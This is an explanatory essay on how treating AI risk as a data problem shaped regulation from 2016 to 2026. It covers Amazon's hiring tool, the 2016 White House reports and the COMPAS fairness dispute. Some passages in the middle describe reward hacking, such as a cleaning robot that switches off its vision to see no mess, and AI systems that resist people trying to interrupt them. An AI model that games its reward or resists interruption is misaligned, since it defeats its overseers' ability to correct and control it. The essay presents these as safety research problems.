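# How treating AI risk as a data problem shaped regulation, 2016 to 2026

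## What it means to treat AI risk as a data problem

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples, called training data. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default supplies records of earlier loans, and a training procedure turns those records into a model, a mathematical function that takes a new applicant's details and returns a score. Much of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) uses this method, and from about 2016 governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain began to write policy for it.

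Until about 2021, much AI policy treated discrimination as the main harm. The usual word for it became "bias", meaning systematic differences in errors or outcomes between groups of people. (Statisticians use the word more widely, for any systematic departure from a true value.) Flawed training data became the usual explanation, and better data became the usual remedy. Real cases supported this set of views, called the data framing here, but collecting data is only one part of building and deploying a model.

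### One hiring tool, stage by stage

Amazon began building software in 2014 to screen job applications. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and the tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

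The work starts with collecting data. Amazon's examples were résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this representation bias, meaning that the data hold too few examples of some group for the model to do well on it. Even an accurate sample can have this problem, since a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of the sample, which may be too few. They distinguish this from historical bias, in which the data are accurate and the problem is in the world they describe. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched the facts would show almost only men.

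Next, someone has to choose the target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. Employers want good employees, but databases don't record who is "good", so employers pick something measurable to stand in for it. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that this choice is subjective, and that one definition of "good" may disadvantage women or minorities much more than another. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, interprets Amazon as having used its past hiring choices as a stand-in for the choices it wanted to make. If so, any prejudice in the old decisions became part of the definition of a good candidate.

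Engineers then set the objective, the number that training tries to improve, which is usually an average. Training looks for the function f that makes the average of J(f(x), y) as small as possible, where x is a candidate's details, y is the recorded outcome and J is the penalty for a wrong answer. A low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 95 of every 100 examples are men. A model that errs on 2% of the men and 20% of the women has an average error of 2.9%, while a model that errs on 4% of each has an average error of 4%, so the objective favours the unequal one. Engineers could reverse that result by adding a penalty for the gap between the groups, or by balancing the sample, which would put the averages at 11% and 4%. The same harm can therefore be remedied through either the objective or the data. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*,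 the civil liberties lawyer Goodman traced part of Amazon's problem to the goal itself, writing that a tool that looks for résumés resembling those in the training set is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

During training, the procedure adjusts the model to fit the examples. Amazon's models came to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", along with graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which turned up more often on men's résumés. Words like these are proxies, details that carry information about a trait without naming it. Amazon edited the programs to ignore particular terms, but Dastin's sources said this was no guarantee against other discriminatory ways of sorting people. (Cofone writes that the edited system went on guessing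 candidates' sex from other words, which goes further than those sources did.)

Training also involves choices that have little to do with who is in the dataset. Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, lists the length of training and the size of the model among the choices that can produce unequal results. It also cites the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's argument that models add bias of their own. Testing may not reveal these problems, because if the test set is also mostly men, poor results for women barely lower the overall score.

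Deploying the tool means deciding how people will use its output. One of Dastin's sources said the aim was to feed in 100 résumés: "it will spit out the top five, and we'll hire those." A cut-off like that turns a small difference in score into a rejection. The sources said that in practice recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. The reporting shows that the rankings were skewed, but not that any particular woman lost a job because of them.

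An employer could go further and let the system act. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, associates misuse and overreliance with a shift "from assistive to autonomous use". Amazon's tool apparently never acted on its own. If it had begun sending rejections itself, the data and the model would have been the same, but no recruiter would have reviewed a bad score before the applicant was rejected. Autonomy would also have carried risks beyond discrimination, because the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that Dastin's sources described as almost random. A recruiter could ignore those recommendations, but a system with the authority to make offers would have hired those people.

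### Three claims that usually travel together

Treating AI risk as a data problem combines three claims: that the main harm is discrimination, that this discrimination comes mainly from the data, and that the remedy is better data. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the rest.

A model can have a data problem, in the sense that something is wrong with the examples it learns from, that more data won't fix. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with an invented story. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, collects many more pictures of women, and sees the problem shrink. A colleague whose hiring model rates women poorly tries the same thing, but nothing changes, because the model learns from ratings that people gave to candidates, and more ratings from the same people carry the same prejudice.

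A defender of the data framing can fairly answer that "better" data need not mean more data, and that the second engineer should correct the ratings. Techniques for relabelling examples exist, but to correct a rating someone must first decide what a good candidate is, which is the choice of target variable again. People who disagree about whether "the data" are to blame are partly disagreeing about whether that choice counts as data. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of Suresh and Guttag's scheme, which lists three sources of harm in generating data and four in building and using models. These counts don't show which sources matter most, since one bad dataset may do more damage than everything else combined.

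A critic can also see discrimination as AI's central harm but reject both the usual explanation, biased data, and the usual remedy, debiasing. *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, takes roughly this position. Debiasing means changing data, training or outputs to reduce measured differences between groups. The report accepts that AI systems worsen discrimination, but objects that European policy papers treated cleaned datasets as a guarantee of fair systems. It points out that statistical tests of fairness can conflict, so no single model passes them all, and that a company that debiases its own product gets to decide what counts as discrimination. Sarah Chander's foreword adds, without giving a count, that most harms to marginalised groups come from the wider setting in which AI systems operate.

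Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, discuss a 2015 case in which Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real and cancelled their accounts. More Indigenous names in the training data might have prevented the errors, but would not have addressed whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all. Accurate systems can also do harm. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone is still dangerous when an oppressive government uses it.

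The word "discrimination" may also cover several different harms in a single policy document. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, a 2014 paper, collected complaints about data analysis from regulators, advocates, journalists and people in the industry, and found that they described quite different worries as fears of discrimination.

### The legal starting point

American lawyers had a detailed account of the problem before most of the policy appeared. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), which the *California Law Review* published in its final form in 2016, examines how US employment law would handle discrimination that nobody intended. Under the disparate impact doctrine of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker first shows that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer may reply that the practice is job-related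 and consistent with business necessity, and the worker may then point to a less discriminatory alternative.

Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, fits the employer's reply rather well because its purpose is to find what predicts performance. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst divided the troublesome models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Existing law can in theory deal with an inaccurate model, but has more difficulty with an accurate one. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would leave. It dropped the factor because where Americans live correlates with race, but other companies kept using it. Better data would not help the people such a model excludes, because the prediction is already correct.

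Barocas and Selbst give strong support to the claim that flawed data causes the problem, but rather little to the claim that correcting the data will fix it. They write in their abstract that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with," which could summarize the data framing. But they also warn there that where past discrimination has shaped the records, there is frequently "no obvious method to adjust historical data". The testimony's list of what goes wrong also puts the definition of the problem before the examples.

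Cofone argued in the *Hastings Law Journal* in 2019 that the law can regulate algorithms through the information people feed them, and titled one part of the argument "It Is All in the Data". According to the article, an algorithm's output follows its input, whereas people do not reliably change their judgments when given different information, so rules about information should work better on algorithms than they did on human managers.

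Hiding race or sex from the model is not enough, because proxies remain, and their number may be endless. It also brings two legal duties into conflict, because avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring the protected trait, while avoiding disparate impact means taking it into account. Cofone proposes altering the data before training, rather than simply collecting more, so that they resemble the population as it would look without structural inequality. If police make more arrests where they already patrol most, additional arrest records will lead police back to the same streets. The altered data would be deliberately unrepresentative, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that equates good data with representative data.

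Cofone's argument is broader than his article's title suggests. He concedes that people must choose what to predict before a computer processes any data. Shrishak later warned that regulators who rely only on adjusting training data may wrongly believe the bias is gone.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Political scientists and communication scholars use the term "framing" for what happens when a complicated problem acquires one standard description. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a particular reading of it. A frame can include a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In the cold war frame of American foreign news, a civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgment and US support for the other side was the remedy. In the data framing, the problem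 is unequal outcomes, the cause is flawed datasets, the judgment is that repeating past prejudice is unjust, and the remedy is better data.

Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When subjects were told that a programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the identical programme was described as leaving 400 to die, support fell to 22%. Frames also work by leaving things out. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war likely later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, people can argue vigorously about how best to debias a hiring tool without discussing whether the employer should have one.

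The causes of a problem and its remedies are logically separate, but in politics they tend to be presented together. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a study of public opinion on poverty, crime, terrorism and racial inequality, distinguishes responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, describes a problem definition as a package that includes an account of causes and a theory of how to improve matters, and finds that such packages seem to influence what governments do.

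The diagnosis also affects who regulates. If lopsided records cause unfair hiring, the natural remedies are standards for datasets, and a data protection authority seems a suitable supervisor. If the fault lies in what employers choose to predict, an employment regulator should handle it. Either body might call for a bias audit, a test that compares a system's results across groups such as sex or race. But if the concern is model-level behaviour, meaning what a trained model can and tends to do across many uses, the government needs people who can run experiments on models, because they can learn only part of this from an inventory of the training data.

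This evidence makes it plausible that the data framing shaped regulation, but does not show that it did. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects answered a question on the spot, whereas laws take years and involve many people. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Balayn and Gürses argue that reliance on debiasing diverts attention from inequality and the power of technology companies, but they do not measure this effect. Evidence that it did so would not show that it also diverted attention from autonomous systems.

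Later rules offer a way to test the idea that AI risk is a data problem. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk because of their intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. It has separate provisions for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. It also addresses systemic risk, the large-scale risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Some American laws likewise apply specifically to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

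If treating AI risk as a data problem drew attention away from other concerns, there should be evidence that officials knew about those concerns and set them aside to focus on data. If it created attention to AI risk, later rules should have reused the staff, audits or legal duties it had produced. It may also have had neither effect, if the newer rules came from different people with different concerns.

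## The White House reports of 2016

The Obama administration published two reports in 2016 that dealt with the risks of AI. *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, published in May, concerns discrimination. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, covers topics from drones to machines more intelligent than people. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, helped write the May report and signed the October report's covering letter.

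### A privacy review that turned to discrimination

The May report grew out of a 2014 review of "big data", then the usual term for collecting and analysing very large datasets. John Podesta, the presidential adviser who led the review, said its goal was to assess whether privacy laws and policies were sufficient. According to PBS's *White House says big data used discriminate Americans*, discrimination emerged as an unexpected concern in meetings with business leaders and privacy advocates. Civil rights leaders described employers who mapped where job applicants lived and rated them on it, particularly for low-paid service jobs. Wade Henderson, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American advocacy groups, told reporters that big data was "supercharging the potential for discrimination". Officials took up the point in the White House's *Fact Sheet Big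 Data and Privacy Working Group Review* (2014), writing that big data must not systematically disadvantage certain groups, "whether inadvertently or intentionally".

Civil rights groups therefore helped put discrimination on the agenda, but they did not blame flawed data in the example they gave. The addresses could be entirely accurate, as in the Evolv case. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016) records that Henderson welcomed the May report and mentions the coalition's work with 13 other groups in 2014.

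### The May report on data and design

Smith's co-authors were DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, and Cecilia Muñoz, who directed the Domestic Policy Council, according to mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016). The three began by disputing the assumption that big data is objective. They then set out two challenges, listed in the table of contents reproduced by Data Science Central as "Inputs to an Algorithm" and "The Design of Algorithmic Systems and Machine Learning".

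Summaries from the time attribute about as many faults to design as to data, though the count depends on how the faults are divided. The Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* lists incomplete, outdated and unrepresentative datasets, and GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination* adds poorly selected data. The design faults are that programmers may give an input the wrong weight, a system may narrow the options people see, its workings may be too opaque to check, and its users may misread the relationships between data points.

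Nextgov's *White House techies explore the intersection of big data and ethics* (2016) quotes an example about navigation apps that includes both kinds of fault. If an app collects traffic speeds only from smartphone owners, its results will be more accurate where they are concentrated, and collecting speeds more widely would help. But an app that looks for the fastest route may also favour roads, discourage public transport and create "transit deserts". Perfect speed data would not change that, because the problem is what the designers chose to optimise.

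Each of the four case studies starts from an existing problem, describes how data might help, and then turns to the risk.

| Area | Existing problem | What data might do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Many Americans have a thin credit file or none | Help lenders reach people without the usual records | Discriminatory decisions, and errors that consumers don't know how to correct |
| Employment | Ordinary hiring screens out people with suitable skills | Uncover or reduce discrimination | A preference for applicants who live nearby may favour some racial or economic groups |
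| Higher education | Students struggle to choose a college, get in and stay enrolled | Widen opportunities for the students who most need them | Discrimination in admissions |
| Criminal justice | Police want new ways to increase safety and trust | Make policing more transparent, and identify officers likely to use excessive force | Unequal treatment and outcomes |

People who wanted wider use of data welcomed the optimistic half of this pattern. The Center for Data Innovation's *The White House Is Starting to Get It Right on Big Data* (2016) described a shift in the administration's thinking since the 2014 review and gave the hiring of Patil, a technology industry veteran, as one likely reason.

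The May report was more cautious about remedies. Schneier (2016), in *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination*, quoted the White House's announcement that the report's purpose was "not to offer remedies" but to identify issues and prompt research and action. The report did recommend research on auditing and testing algorithms, and it called for people to be able to correct data about themselves and appeal against decisions. An appeal can help even someone whose data are correct. The report thus supports only part of the data framing. It concentrates on discrimination, as expected of a civil rights report, but it attributes discrimination to both data and design, and its recommendations go well beyond fixing datasets.

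At least one article contrasted this kind of harm with more dramatic ones five months before the administration gave its own view of superintelligence. The Next Web's *The White House has significant concerns about artificial intelligence* (2016) assured readers that the concern was not Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and called subtle automated decisions about credit or housing "more immediate".

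### Fairness and safety in the October report

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, set up in May 2016, wrote the October report after five public workshops. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person. The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. The White House also asked for written comments and received 161.

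The October report discusses fairness and safety in the same chapter because its authors considered the two technically related. In both, engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to gather evidence that justifies confidence in a system. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) lists the October report as part of a series on civil rights, after the 2014 review, a Federal Trade Commission report on how existing law applies to commercial data use, and the May report.

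*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* states the data framing plainly in its pages on fairness. "AI needs good data," it says of criminal justice, warning that incomplete or biased data can make bias worse. The next page describes a case that does not fit this diagnosis. Moritz Hardt, a researcher at Google, imagined a model that learns to detect false names and treats a unique first name as a warning sign. The rule works for most people, but it wrongly flags members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names. Representative data would not prevent this, as Suresh and Guttag also later pointed out.

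They drew a similar lesson from a real photo-captioning model that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla" after performing well on most photos. They suggested extensively testing how the model labels human faces, with people checking some of the results. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued at the Pittsburgh workshop for listing many possible bad outcomes and writing specialised tests for each.

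The council did treat better data as a remedy for the dangers of automated vehicles, which have nothing to do with discrimination. It recommended that companies and researchers share more safety data, as commercial aviation already did. A machine-learning system is more likely to handle a situation correctly if its training data include a similar one, so developers need many examples of rare and dangerous events. American roads have about one death for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with that death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, so testers would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that automated vehicles were no more dangerous than human drivers.

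For safety more broadly, the authors relied on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the October report reproduces the paper's five problems in full, with a cleaning robot as the example:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
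- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and people cannot check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Distributional shift comes closest to a data problem, since training examples from offices would help. Reward hacking arises from the objective, and a larger dataset would not necessarily prevent it. Most of the five problems become more serious as a system gains autonomy, because a robot that only suggested where to mop could not break the vase.

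### The finding on superintelligence

The council used "General AI" to mean a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It described the fear that such a system might design better successors until people could no longer understand or control them, which at worst could lead to human extinction. It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

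*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to deal with present ones while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It added that superintelligence deserved some attention as a matter of prudence but should not be the main driver of policy.

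The argument depends partly on a forecast. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away, and its covering letter called General AI very unlikely within 20 years. Yet the report also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought it at least 50% likely by 2040, which was 24 years away. The report described such predictions as highly uncertain.

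Officials therefore knew about the risk of superintelligence and deliberately gave it a low priority. One would expect this if the data framing had displaced other concerns, but one would also expect officials to have cited discrimination as a reason for postponing work on superintelligence. The present risks they named in that passage were security, privacy and safety. They discussed discrimination for several pages elsewhere, but not as a reason for the postponement.

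### What respondents asked for

*White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains excerpts from 14 of the 161 written comments. MIRI, which studies the safety of advanced AI, chose comments about safety and long-term outcomes, so the excerpts show the range of opinion on those subjects but not how common each opinion was.

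Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed research on scalable oversight, reward hacking, interruptibility, and value learning. The first two also appear in *Concrete Problems*. Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist people who try to stop it, and value learning means inferring what users want without asking them directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that most researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. But it worried about autonomous systems that act faster and more widely than people can monitor, such as high-speed financial trading systems, and suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings.

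Others wanted less alarm. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI rejected that account in his own submission, writing that the concern is that a system may pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the stronger objection that nobody had quantified the risk and that officials should not present speculation as a known danger. It was right that no reliable estimate existed, but that is also a reason to fund research.

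Few of these groups treated fairness and safety as competing concerns. Google, for example, praised both *Concrete Problems* and work on bias by researchers such as Hardt in a single paragraph. The council also reported a general consensus among commenters against broad regulation of AI. Soares agreed and recommended technical research instead.

After the October report appeared, MIRI called it "very promising" and its policy recommendations on General AI reasonable. MIRI was a leading institute among people worried about advanced AI, so its approval is strong evidence that the administration did not shut them out. It is weaker evidence that the policies were adequate, because MIRI had asked for research and had advised against broad regulation.

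### Were the right policies the same either way?

The council's argument works for any measure whose benefits from reducing ordinary harms outweigh its drawbacks, because such a measure is worth adopting however unlikely superintelligence is. That plausibly covers hiring technical experts into agencies, developing safety engineering and monitoring progress, all of which the council recommended. When the ordinary benefits are smaller than the drawbacks, as they may be for delaying a useful model that has passed every ordinary test, the decision also depends on how likely the fears are to prove justified and how much the measure would help if they did. People who disagree about that likelihood may reasonably want different policies.

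Evaluating models before release fits partly with treating AI risk as a data problem and partly with concern that a model might resist interruption. Moore's method of listing bad outcomes and testing for them would suit a general-purpose model as well as a photo captioner. Andrew Critch of MIRI recommended something similar in his submission, based on the computer security practice of trying to break one's own system. But a test of whether a model resists interruption is expensive, and someone who thinks such behaviour impossible would see little benefit in it.

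The council's testing recommendations also applied to particular uses. It recommended that federal agencies verify the systems they used for consequential decisions about individuals, and review the terms of grants that paid for such systems elsewhere. Later American bias audit laws also focus on particular uses, while separate laws for frontier models put duties on developers. In 2016 the council asked companies only to keep the government informed of their progress. It foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive, but did not recommend requiring them to disclose anything.

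The October report describes a 2012 Defense Department directive that already required official approval for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials had to review these weapons once before formal development and again before fielding. The council did not propose anything comparable for civilian AI.

In the report's defence, it covered the near to medium term, and there were no general-purpose models like the later ones to evaluate. President Obama made a similar case in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, suggesting that benchmarks could show general intelligence developing and that people could then "see it coming and figure it out". The council accordingly asked its subcommittee to watch for milestones. One milestone suggested by researchers was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese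 into French or write Russian poetry. None of the 23 recommendations specified what the government should do once a milestone was reached.

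## Two risk scores: COMPAS in the courts and a cost-based score in hospitals

In May 2016, the month of the White House report on big data and civil rights, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published a study of software that courts used to predict which defendants would commit new crimes. In October 2019, researchers published a study of software that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Both studies reported bias against Black people, but cleaner or more representative data would not have removed the central problem in either case.

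### ProPublica's study of Broward County

The courtroom software was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for the risk of recidivism, or return to crime. Northpointe kept the formula secret.

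ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because the county used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 people who were scored before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to public criminal records. Following Northpointe's guide, they looked for new offences within two years, which in practice meant new arrests. They treated any score above four as a prediction of higher risk.

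They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with at least two years of records. The results for the two largest groups are below. "Recidivists" are people whom the police arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recidivists, as a share of the group | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-recidivists with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
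| False negative rate: share of recidivists with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of people with a higher-risk score who were recidivists | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news story that accompanied the analysis, described the software in its subtitle as "biased against blacks". The reporters had measured the results of COMPAS without seeing its formula, so they could show that its errors differed by race but not what in its design caused the difference.

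*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied the cut-off for screening dates, which inflated the overall recidivism rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures, but ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates change little. The false positive rate is calculated only among non-recidivists, and the false negative rate only among recidivists.

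### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard "predictive parity", which means that precision, the share of people with a higher-risk score who were later arrested again, is the same in each group. She confirmed that COMPAS met it, within the margin of error, at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones. ProPublica had measured something different, the share of people not arrested again who had received a higher-risk score. An innocent defendant would want to know ProPublica's figure, while Northpointe's is more useful to a judge looking at the score.

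Chouldechova showed that a score usually cannot satisfy both standards. Take a group of N people in which a share p are recidivists; p is called the base rate. If the score misses a share FNR of the recidivists, it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. If its precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not recidivists gives the false positive rate:

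FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of recidivists in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the first group has a base rate of 50%, the score correctly flags 300 of its 500 recidivists. A precision of 60% means that it also wrongly flags 200 people, or 40% of the 500 non-recidivists. If the second group has a base rate of 40%, the score correctly flags 240 of its 400 recidivists and wrongly flags 160 people, or about 27% of the 600 non-recidivists. The score treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's standard, but a non-recidivist in the first group is one and a half times as likely to be flagged.

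Miss rates also differed in Broward County, which widened the gap. Differences in criminal history explain only part of it. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

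An engineer could equalise the false positive rates, but then the precision or the share of recidivists missed would have to differ between the groups. If the precision stayed at the level for white defendants, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would mean missing about 70% of Black recidivists, up from 28%. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. That would reduce the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy, but courts would then have to treat two people with the same score differently because of race. Cofone described much the same conflict between legal duties in hiring.

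Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration:** of the people who receive a score of 30%, about 30% are recidivists, in each group.
- **Balance among non-recidivists:** their average score is the same in each group.
- **Balance among recidivists:** their average score is the same in each group.

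A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. It can approximately meet them only if one of those situations approximately holds. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of judges estimating probabilities by hand would face the same conflict.

### What better data would and would not change

Error-free data would not resolve this conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the score's designer knows the true probability of recidivism for every combination of recorded details. Even then, uncertainty remains because two people with identical records may behave differently. As long as that uncertainty exists and base rates differ, the conditions conflict.

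Richer data could still reduce the conflict. If a score had a precision of 90% and missed only 10% of recidivists, the formula would give false positive rates of 10% and about 7% for the two imaginary groups, rather than 40% and 27%. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. ProPublica found that it ranked the risk of two random defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There is therefore a reasonable case for collecting more informative data for such scores, although nobody knows how predictable crime is.

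Using arrests as the outcome raises a separate problem, because arrests measure crime imperfectly. Chouldechova cited federal figures showing that the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, but the police catch five out of six offenders in the first group and two out of three in the second. The arrest records will show base rates of 50% and 40%, the same as in the example above, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

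The Broward County records do not show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% arose in this way. More arrest records would not help, and a study that checks predictions against arrests, as ProPublica's did, has the same weakness as the score. This is partly a data problem, because the records give a distorted picture of crime, and partly a problem with the target variable, because the designers chose to predict arrests.

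### The courts and legislatures

By 2016 several state legislatures had already encouraged or required risk scores, mostly to reduce reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed some of their laws. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider risk assessment results. Ohio told its corrections department to select a single "validated" tool for purposes that included sentencing, and Louisiana allowed some courts to use one. Validation usually means checking that scores predict recidivism. A tool can pass that check and still have very different false positive rates for different groups, as COMPAS did.

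The Wisconsin court considered COMPAS in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

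Loomis argued on appeal that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He objected that he could not check the formula because it was secret, that the score described groups instead of him personally, and that it took sex into account. The justices rejected all three arguments on 13 July 2016, seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared.

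The justices answered the first objection mainly by pointing to the data. The report attached to Loomis's file listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests, and the justices noted that he could verify them. He could also argue that other information suggested the scores were wrong. But checking the answers would not tell him how much each one counted toward the scores, which was what he wanted to challenge.

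The justices reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and ProPublica's figures from there support the point. Of the women with high-risk scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The justices accepted a protected trait as an input because it improved accuracy. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. The US Supreme Court has struck down a law under the equal protection clause even though the law relied on accurate generalisations about the sexes.

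The court did restrict how judges could use COMPAS. They could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. Judges also had to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score had to carry written warnings:

- Northpointe had refused to disclose how the formula weighs its factors.
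- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to validate it in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe had developed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

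The warning about the national sample describes an ordinary data problem that a study of Wisconsin offenders would help with. The state had adopted COMPAS for its corrections officers in 2012 without such a study. The warning about race is vaguer because it mentions a dispute but doesn't include the error rates or explain how to allow for them. The justices cited ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's objection to it, but said they were in no position to evaluate the research. Kleinberg and colleagues published their proof two months later, so the court could not have drawn on it.

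The restrictions on use address the cause of the harm more directly. Chouldechova showed that if people with high scores receive a longer penalty than everyone else, the average difference in penalty between non-recidivists in the two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward County rates and an extra penalty of one year, a Black non-recidivist would on average serve about two and a half months longer than a white one. If a high score cannot lengthen a sentence, that difference disappears, even though the error rates remain just as unequal.

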